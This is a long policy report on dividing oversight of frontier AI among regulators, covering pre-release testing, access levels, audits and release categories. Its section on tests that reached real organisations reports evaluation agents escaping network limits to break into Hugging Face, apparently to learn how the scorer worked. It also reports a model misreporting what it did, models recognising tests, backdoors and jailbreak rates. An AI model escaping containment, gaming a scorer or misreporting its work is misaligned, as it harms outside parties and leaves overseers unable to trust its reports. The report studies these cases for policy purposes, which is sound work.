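The AEC is the clearest case of a split between promotion and regulation. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and two successor agencies began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over regulation. Weapons and the promotion of nuclear power went to what is now the Department of Energy, according to the NRC's *Governing Legislation*. The NRC (2014) credits the split with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry", but the split created the NRC, so it is not a neutral judge.

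In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported that October, found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given overall safety priority. An NRC commissioner told the inquiry that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The split had changed the agency's legal mission at once, but four years later some senior staff still had the AEC's promotional outlook.

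It is unknown whether the split made reactors safer. In 1969 the AEC authorised construction of the reactor that was later damaged at Three Mile Island, so much of the problem predated the NRC. The United States has not had a comparable accident since 1979, but the reforms that followed Three Mile Island could explain that at least as well as the split.

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced safety rules. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in American history. Within a month the Interior Secretary ordered the service to be split, and by October 2011 separate offices for leasing, revenue and safety had replaced it, all still within the Interior Department.

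The effect on safety is again unknown. American waters have not had another spill on that scale, but such spills are so rare that a decade or so without one would not be surprising even if the split had made no difference. The government also tightened its rules on well design and equipment around the same time. The split did not address every cause of lax oversight. Before the spill, some inspectors had accepted meals and sports tickets from oil companies, and inspectors at an agency that deals only with safety could do so just as easily.

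The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a different sort of precedent because it delegated work to the company it regulated. Boeing employees carried out much of the certification of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. During development, Boeing had given the software more power over the aircraft, and not all FAA officials understood the change.

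In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. Other Boeing employees had told a different part of the FAA, which was judging whether the aircraft was airworthy, about the software's wider role. The case is therefore evidence against letting a developer certify its own product. It also shows a risk of dividing the tasks, because one FAA office had information that another badly needed, and the separation between them helped Boeing's pilots get away with the deception.

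Congress responded in December 2020 by giving the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf. No 737 MAX has crashed from the same cause since, mainly because Boeing redesigned the software. But in January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. It isn't clear how much the delegation reform improved safety overall.

The three cases are a skewed sample, because each reform followed a visible failure. Disasters prompted the changes at the Minerals Management Service and the FAA, and the AEC had lost public confidence in its safety work before Congress split it. Combined agencies that work well attract much less attention. The cases give good reason to think that mixed missions and delegated certification are dangerous, but they provide very little evidence that a split fixes the problem.

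### What American law requires

The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, separates some roles within an agency. Under 5 U.S.C. 554(d), an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide that case or a factually related one, except as a witness or lawyer in public proceedings.

This rule offers AI developers little protection at present. It applies when a statute requires a formal hearing on the record, and Executive Order 14409 is not a statute and provides for no hearing. Even if Congress created a licence with formal hearings, Section 554(d) makes exceptions for initial licence applications and for the heads of an agency. Section 554(a) also excludes decisions that rest solely on tests, along with military and foreign affairs functions. An agency could plausibly argue that one of these exceptions covers a decision to hold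 back a new model because of its benchmark score. If Congress wanted to keep investigators and judges apart, writing the separation into the new law would be safer.

The Constitution doesn't require much more. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical board investigated a doctor and then planned to hold its own hearing on whether to suspend his licence. He argued that the same people could not fairly do both. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It presumed officials are honest and required a challenger to show that combining the roles created a serious risk of actual bias or prejudgment.

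The Court recognised that the risk of bias is too high in some cases, such as when the decision-maker has a financial interest in the outcome or has received personal abuse or criticism from the party being judged. A developer that had quarrelled publicly with the official in charge of its release might therefore have a better case than the doctor did. But Congress can generally let one agency both test and classify models, so whether to divide the tasks is mostly a policy question.

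### The case against division

Critics of division can propose putting the tasks in separate offices of one agency, with different staff and rules about what the offices may discuss with each other. This would be cheaper, but how well it works depends on which objection to combining the tasks it is meant to answer.

The shortage of experts is the most serious objection during the transition period. Laffont advises developing countries to begin with fairly centralised regulation, train more regulators and divide the work later. Rich countries are in a similar position with frontier AI, because few people can test these models well and companies pay them far more than governments do. If a country has 40 such people, dividing them equally among four bodies could leave none able to test a model thoroughly. Separate offices could share specialists, which would help a great deal but also weaken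 the separation. The shortage is a weaker objection to moving trusted access or vulnerability routing elsewhere, because those tasks depend more on knowing hospitals, banks and software maintainers.

Division also slows decisions. The government acted against Fable 5 within three days of its release, which would have been difficult if four agencies had each waited for the previous one's report. If every agency has a veto, even a safe model has more chances to be rejected. Separate offices under one director would solve much of this, because the director could set a deadline and settle disputes. Under any arrangement, some tasks can be done at the same time. For example, maintainers can start repairing the flaws a model has found before anyone has classified the model.

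Dividing the tasks may also leave nobody clearly responsible for a bad result. If a dangerous model gets out, the tester can say that it reported the risk, the classifier can say that the report was vague, and both can blame whoever chose the recipients. The line between two agencies' jobs can be unclear, as it sometimes is in Australia, where one body designs the economic regulation of the electricity market and another implements it. The same difficulty arises in AI between setting a threshold and deciding whether a model has passed it. A single agency has an advantage because its head is responsible for the whole result. Separate agencies could get some of the same benefit if a law named one official to make and sign the final decision.

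Companies may also choose the most lenient body. In 2007, for example, Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, changed its legal form and so moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished that regulator. But this problem comes from giving several bodies the same power, so giving each task to only one body would avoid it. Separate offices would avoid it too, as long as developers couldn't choose between them. Two rival testers would bring the problem back unless both had to test every model.

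When several agencies have overlapping powers, a president can also use whichever one is most willing to act. The Commerce Department, which is only an adviser under the June order, was the agency that acted against Anthropic, though it may have been chosen for another reason.

Finally, each additional body that holds an unreleased model, a secret benchmark or a list of unrepaired flaws is another target for spies and thieves. If each of four bodies had an independent 5% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 19%. But if one body holds everything, a single leak can expose it all. In 2017 the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that researchers widely attribute to the NSA, and attackers soon used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Separate offices within one agency would reduce the risk only if each held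 just the secrets it needed. The same precaution would work between agencies. For example, a body that chooses recipients needs to know a model's category but doesn't need a copy of the model.

Separate offices thus deal with many of the practical objections, and they are probably good enough to stop a junior official from being lenient with a company. They are a much weaker safeguard when the agency head has a stake in the result, because the head can overrule a tester, move the tester to another job or cut the testing budget. The exception in Section 554(d) also lets the head take part in both the investigation and the decision. This is a strong reason not to give sole control of testing and flaw reports to an agency that wants to use the results for its own operations.

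Moving a task to another agency doesn't help, however, if the pressure comes from the president. The Treasury Secretary, the Director of the NSA and the Director of CISA all work for the president, who can dismiss them. A developer that wants a lenient decision might have to win over each of them, but a president who wants to punish a developer can give all three the same instruction. Dividing the tasks among executive agencies therefore protects much better against capture by developers than against capture by the government.

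## Testing what a model can do

Laffont's work suggests that two testers for the same danger are harder to corrupt than one. A second tester only helps if it can run a good test, which for frontier AI depends largely on what the developer lets it see. A pre-release test has six steps: agreeing on the question, getting access to the model, drawing out its best performance, scoring the result, estimating the uncertainty and reporting.

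### The six steps

A tester has to turn a vague worry, such as "this model could help someone attack a power company", into a question that can be measured. An absolute question asks whether the model can break into a network, while a comparative one asks how much it adds to the tools attackers already have. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that in June more than 100 cybersecurity specialists told the Trump administration that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". For such a model, the absolute question may give a worrying answer and the comparative one a reassuring answer. A developer that sets its own question can pick the one that suits it. A government tester may know what hostile states are attempting but can't always tell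 the company, and a private tester usually has to accept a scope the developer has agreed to.

The developer can test every version of the model for as long as it wants. Everyone else needs its permission to test before release. Outsiders also need a version with weaker safeguards, because a model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers frequently give CAISI such versions, and some private testers have received them too. A tester without early access has to wait for the public product, which is too late to prevent a bad release. The company's usage limits may also not allow enough attempts for a sound result.

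Drawing out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation, is probably the hardest step. A score shows what the model managed with the prompts, tools and time it had, so its real ability could be higher. Better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work over many steps, can raise the score without any change to the model. The developer knows most about elicitation but has a reason to stop early if the score is conveniently low. Outsiders have less reason to stop but often run out of time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. An attacker can spend months on a released model. Models may also recognise a test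 and behave differently, so good behaviour in a test may not continue in ordinary use.

A test is easy to score when the task has a clear end, such as taking control of the last machine on a network, but chemistry is harder to score. Scale AI and CAISI built a chemistry test called DualChem, with 600 questions that experts selected and PhD-level reviewers checked. About 30 frontier models answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models also answered most of the questions they had identified as open to misuse, a weakness in their safeguards that a test of knowledge alone would have missed.

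A model can make mistakes on the way to a correct final answer, so a grader needs to see every step. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent that books the right flight but makes a serious error in the process. Outside testers can record what a model does, but they may need the developer's permission to read its reasoning.

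A tester estimates the uncertainty by repeating the task, which mostly takes money and time. A developer can run hundreds of attempts on its own computers. Outsiders can learn more from a few attempts if the developer shares log-probabilities, which indicate how likely the model was to produce each possible next word.

A developer can choose to publish only the results it likes, and it can influence what outsiders publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses their private information. OpenAI once assured METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance is useful, but much weaker than seeing the results. Government testers are less dependent on the company's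 approval, but their own superiors can suppress or spin a report.

### How much outsiders can see

Charnock and colleagues sort outside access into three levels. Black-box access lets a tester question a model and read its answers. White-box access also lets the tester examine the model's internal calculations, and grey-box access falls between the two.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Suggested use |
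|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including the model's written reasoning and versions with safeguards removed | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, how its safeguards work, and statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: adds log-probabilities and further training on the tester's own data | Adds a detailed account of how the company ran its tests | At least 20 business days | Models with significantly greater abilities |
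| AL3 | White-box: adds full access to internal calculations and safety filters | Adds full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps in ability, or release decisions that depend on the test |

The three levels are an interpretation of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it precisely. The preprint treats AL1 as the minimum under the code, but outside testers have often had less access than that. Those who examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had access for about a week.

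The American order of June 2026 allows at most 30 days, barely longer than the European minimum of 20 business days (28 calendar days).

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 when a release decision depends on the test, but they report that no outsider had yet tried white-box testing on a model whose developer keeps it private. Deep access could also let a tester learn enough to copy parts of the model, and a leak could show attackers how to get around its safeguards. They consider AL2 clearly feasible, since the developer can keep the model on its own servers and let testers work through a controlled connection. AL2 is therefore a reasonable demand during the transition period, while AL3 would probably delay releases until companies and testers had learned to do it safely.

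More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, testers who can see log-probabilities need fewer attempts, which saves time. But black-box testers may never find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour), however much the company tells them about the model's training.

### What ten attempts establish

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts. In May, the institute reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model had completed it in six of ten.

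The table shows that ten attempts give little support for the conclusion that the model became twice as good in a month. The ranges come from the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard calculation that assumes each attempt is independent.

| Successes in ten attempts | Observed success rate | 95% confidence range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (for comparison) | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 (April) | 30% | 7% to 65% |
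| 6 (May) | 60% | 26% to 88% |

The April and May ranges overlap heavily. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, they would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version is probably better, since developers train models to improve them, but these two results are only weak evidence of that. The institute would have needed about 40 attempts with each version to tell a 30% success rate from a 60% one fairly reliably.

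A result of zero would have been even easier to misread, because a model that succeeds one time in ten will still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

The April test still proved that the model can complete this attack, since a single success is enough to do so. The three successes also make a true success rate below about 7% unlikely. Even a 7% rate would be worrying if nobody stopped the attacker from trying again, because ten attempts would give an even chance of at least one success.

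More attempts on the same network would narrow the range but would not show whether the model could take over a different network. A tester with a fixed budget may learn more from five attempts on each of ten networks than from 50 attempts on one. The institute also reported the average number of steps completed, which is often a better guide to progress than the number of complete successes because it includes steps completed in failed attempts.

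### CAISI, the NSA and UK AISI

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. On that day it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Experts from other agencies can take part in its tests, and the agreements allow work in classified settings.

CAISI has no statutory authority. It cannot demand a model or block a release, and the companies can withdraw at any time, as The Next Web points out. Associated Press reports that its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The Next Web puts its staff at fewer than 200, but the real number is probably far lower, because $10 million would pay 200 people only $50,000 each and leave nothing for computers. The office has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for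 Super Intelligence (CAISSI), stopped publishing its evaluations and gone without a permanent head.

The public has lost evaluations like the one CAISI published in 2025, which compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In the same release, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". His department has a duty to promote American business, so readers had good reason to be suspicious. But DeepSeek lets anyone download these models, so other researchers could repeat the tests that used public benchmarks.

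Nobody outside government can check the NSA's classified benchmark for errors. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026). Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the agency relies on a benchmark "you can't see or contest". A badly designed task or a scoring error could therefore go uncorrected for years. The model's developer would be the outsider most likely to notice, but it may never see the assessment.

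The NSA can run some tests that no civilian body can. A US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tried a Mythos model on highly secure government systems, and that it found flaws within hours, though this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems". Breaking into a system is much more serious than finding a flaw in it, and the public can't tell which account is right.

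UK AISI publishes more than CAISI and has more money, but it was still among the bodies that had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A larger budget would help CAISI run more attempts and hire better engineers, but would not by itself get it access to models sooner.

### Auditors and assessors inside the company

A test of a model's abilities leaves out much of what determines whether the model is safe to release, such as how well the company guards it against theft and whether managers listen to bad news. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors assess the whole company. The auditors would check its safety and security claims against confidential records, interview staff, and withdraw a finding once the conditions it depends on no longer hold.

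Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which measure how much confidence an audit deserves, whereas AL1 to AL3 describe what a tester may see. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more private information and less reliance on the company's word. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is yet feasible. An official who relies on today's audits must therefore accept some risk that the developer has misled the auditor.

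To keep auditors from favouring the companies they audit, the proposal would require them to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body, modelled on the American board that oversees corporate auditors, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It is less clear who should pay, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in a larger market for such work.

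Another approach is to put assessors inside the company, with roughly the access of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating a security incident. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

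Embedded assessors are particularly useful for checking whether the company's own tests match its public claims. They can read the test records, question the engineers who ran the tests, and follow up on anything odd the same day. The September paper recommends continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive details from a report but not criticism. Serious problems would go to the company's board and, if that failed, to a government body.

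The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded assessors. But the companies under examination can limit the assessors' access or end the arrangement, as the Associated Press notes. A legal duty would be firmer, such as the one in Illinois' SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. An annual audit will miss much of what happens at a company that releases several models a year, though, so it works better alongside embedded assessment than as a replacement for it.

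### Tests that reached real organisations

During an OpenAI cyber evaluation in July 2026, the company's agents got around restrictions on internet access and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. The evaluation had therefore created the opportunity for the attack and much of the reason for it.

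Anthropic's models also reached outside systems during evaluations. A misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the live internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The affected systems included a security company and 14 others that had installed a malicious software package, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security firm Mitiga. He counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action during training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. He thinks the real total is more than 80 and that about half reached an outside party. Both estimates are his own, and his firm sells protection against such incidents.

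Some victims learned of incidents long after they happened. OpenAI told Australia about one breach after 84 days, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days.

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. The practices focus on the "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and breaks the limits its operator set. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise operators to let agents reach only approved network addresses, plant decoys that reveal when an agent has exceeded its limits, bring in outside auditors, and report incidents to CAISI and the NSA. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that a test should begin only once the organisation's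 leaders are satisfied with the risks.

This is sensible advice, but the agencies wrote it for organisations that train and test AI agents, and the practices are voluntary. They would do little to help a hospital after an escaped agent had damaged its systems.

Whoever runs the test environment should be mainly responsible for containment, because that organisation controls the network and can most easily check whether it is closed. The developer should also have to confirm the arrangements before it hands over a model, especially one with reduced safeguards. In Anthropic's case, each party apparently understood the set-up differently, and a signed statement about internet access might have exposed the mistake. If an outsider is harmed, the developer should compensate them first and then recover the money from its partner if the partner was at fault, because the victim can't see the contract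 between the two and shouldn't have to work out who was to blame.

Heavy liability could drive small private testers out of business and give developers an excuse to refuse access. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, and careful containment could be one of the conditions. Government testers need separate rules because suing a federal agency is difficult. At a minimum, NIST and the NSA should have to follow the practices they wrote for others, and a different body should investigate if one of their tests escapes containment.

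### Which parts of testing need government secrets

Some tests have to be secret. Only a government can test a model on classified networks or build a task from intelligence about what a hostile state is planning. Working exploits for unpatched flaws also need protection, but private companies already keep these confidential without classifying them.

The worry that developers will train their models on the test is a weaker reason to classify it. It justifies hiding the questions, but a civilian agency or a company can do that too. Scale, a company, withholds DualChem's data from developers, and NIST, a civilian agency, started a programme in July that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). An independent expert can inspect hidden questions after signing a confidentiality agreement, whereas inspecting classified ones requires a security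 clearance, which few AI researchers have.

Most of the facts an outsider needs to judge a test could be public. They include which version of the model the tester examined, whether its safeguards were on, how long the tester had, how many attempts the tester made and how uncertain the result is. Learning that a tester made ten attempts in a week would greatly help anyone deciding how far to trust the result, and would be of little use to a hostile state.

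A civilian body could therefore run most of a pre-release test, with the NSA adding a small classified part. CAISI's agreements already allow this, since they cover classified work and testers from other agencies. NSA staff could bring their secret tasks to a test that CAISI runs, and CAISI staff with security clearances could repeat the NSA's part to look for errors. The NSA would still supply knowledge that nobody else has, but it would no longer be the only body able to check its results. CAISI would need far more than $10 million a year to do this work well.

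## Deciding the release category

Turning a test result into a release decision involves setting a threshold, checking whether the model passes it, and choosing the consequence. These steps need different kinds of judgement, which is easy to miss because people call all three "classification" and one body often performs them together. Checking whether the model passes is mostly measurement, while setting the threshold and choosing the consequence depend on how much danger people should accept, and in return for what.

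### Threshold, finding and consequence

In aviation, the regulator decides how much risk is acceptable. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the acceptable frequency of failures that would prevent a safe landing, at one per billion flight hours. A manufacturer can argue that its aircraft meets this limit, but it can't choose a different one.

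OpenAI performs all three acts itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group approves the accounts of how a model could cause severe harm that are used to set its risk thresholds. Staff run automated tests with pass marks fixed in advance. The group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study, and recommends what to do. Senior management makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee. The finding is therefore somewhat separate from the decision about its consequence.

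The thresholds also reflect a value judgement that OpenAI made on the public's behalf about how much harm counts as severe. The company defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that closed every hospital in one city for a week might not qualify, though the company has other safeguards for smaller harms.

| Act | OpenAI's framework | Executive Order 14409 | American aviation |
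|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Safety Advisory Group | Treasury, NSA and CISA jointly, or the NSA's director, depending on how one reads the order | FAA |
| Finding whether the product passes it | Safety Advisory Group | Probably the NSA's director | FAA, partly through manufacturers' employees |
| Choosing the consequence | Senior management | Nobody named | FAA |

Commentary from law firms, such as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), has focused on the NSA's role in the second row. The gap in the third row may matter more. The order itself gives a "covered" model almost no special status and only invites its developer to share it early. But Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, considers a covered model a strong candidate for export controls, which the order's clause against licensing doesn't address. Developers therefore have a good reason not to volunteer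 for a finding, since it could give the government grounds to restrict their models.

### From internal use to open weights

While the order has only two categories, developers use at least five, and the differences between them matter most when something goes wrong.

| Category | Who can use the model | What the developer can do after a mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | Switch it off | GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back |
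| Selected partners | Named organisations | Withdraw access from one or all of them | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Restricted public service | Anyone, but with the most dangerous abilities blocked or reserved | Tighten the safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model | GPT-6 Astra |
| General release | Anyone, with ordinary safeguards | The same | Most commercial chatbots |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Nothing about copies that people already have | DeepSeek's models |

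Internal use of a model can be dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any question of release arose. Ziosi and colleagues observe that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. The review before employee use deserves as much outside attention as the one before public release.

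Open weights differ in kind from the other four categories. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. The developer can't see what these users do, filter their requests or take the model back. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June because it controlled access to it. If it had published the weights, the government's letter would have had no effect on copies people had already downloaded.

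Users can also retrain an open model, and Ziosi and colleagues report that further training can restore dangerous abilities that a developer has tried to remove. New tools can make the model more capable too. A developer can respond when someone discovers a new danger in a model on its own servers, but whoever classifies an open-weight model has to judge it as it might be after other people have worked on it for years. OpenAI's framework partly allows for this, since publishing an existing model's weights can trigger a fresh review, and the tests should then include further training.

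A hospital can use an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and no official can suddenly switch it off. Restricting a new model also achieves little if a similar one is already available for download. These are good reasons to allow open weights for many models, but this category requires stronger evidence than the other release categories because nobody can reverse the decision.

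### A worked example

These figures are invented. Suppose 20% of models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 20% of the rest.

| Test result | Dangerous models | Other models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 160 | 53% |
| Cleared | 20 | 640 | 3% |

Because most models are harmless, a fairly good test still raises many false alarms, and a model it flags is only slightly more likely than not to be dangerous.

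Restricting a model is worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous, multiplied by the harm that restriction would avoid, exceeds the loss from delaying its release. If the harm is 10 times the loss, restricting a flagged model avoids an expected harm of 5.3 times the loss, so it is clearly worthwhile. If the harm is only 1.5 times the loss, the same test result doesn't justify restriction, because the expected harm avoided is 0.8 times the loss. For restricting a cleared model to be worthwhile, the harm would have to exceed 33 times the loss, which is possible if the model might help someone start a pandemic.

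Nobody knows what share of real models is dangerous, but some decisions depend on it less than others. If the harm is 10 times the cost, restricting a flagged model is right as long as at least about 2.5% of models are dangerous. If the harm is 1.5 times the cost, the right decision changes when the share rises from 20% to 31%. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify. They mention the alternative, used in climate planning, of looking for a decision that holds up across many plausible futures. Restriction meets that standard when the harm is 10 times the cost, but not when it is only 1.5 times.

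Better testing would improve the percentages, but it can't settle how many weeks without a useful security tool are worth a given reduction in the risk of a blackout. That is a public choice, because the public would bear most of the harm. A developer that bears the full burden of delay but only a tenth of the harm would count a harm of 10 as 1, and would release the flagged model. An official blamed only for attacks would tend to delay models that should be released.

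### How developers classify their own models

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the most detailed recent example. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

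Without waiting for certainty, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. These precautions worked much like the safety margin that the European Union's code of practice asks companies to build into their thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave such a margin out.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the firm finding on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In work led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. These results are strong evidence of skill, but whether they cover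 "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement.

Two days later OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers had access to its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's rules allowed the launch despite the "Critical" classification because the company had judged the safeguards adequate. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a "Critical" model only until it has specified adequate safeguards.

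The evidence that the safeguards worked was more mixed than the evidence that Astra was dangerous. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This was a large improvement, but about one request in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, although separate filters may have caught some of those. OpenAI's finding that Astra was dangerous seems credible because it went against the company's interest, but its finding that the safeguards were sufficient allowed it to sell the product. An outside decision-maker would therefore add more by judging the safeguards than by judging the danger.

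A company can also change its own rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had promised not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk. The 2025 framework dropped that level. It also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. If every company measures itself against the others, the total risk can grow while each one truthfully claims to have added little. In August 2026, with Astra close to the highest threshold, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

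Anthropic's rules have the same weakness. Its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic also judges its own models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, it concluded that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. Both statements may be true, but Anthropic itself drew the fine distinction between them.

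A company's own rules do sometimes restrain it. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised tasks and on how it reported its work to users (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of OpenAI's November post.

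These decisions were probably costly, and no law is known to have required them. They are good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff can stop a launch, but weaker evidence that the written rules led to the decisions, because Jain described a general bar rather than one of the framework's published capability thresholds. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, and it still had the original Astra to sell. A company with no other strong model and no outside scrutiny might have decided differently.

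Some of these promises now have legal backing. In May OpenAI (2026) published a second framework that explains how its practices align with California's frontier AI law and the European code of practice.

### Compute and capability triggers

A rule first has to identify which models need classifying. Most existing laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many. Executive Order 14409 uses cyber capability instead.

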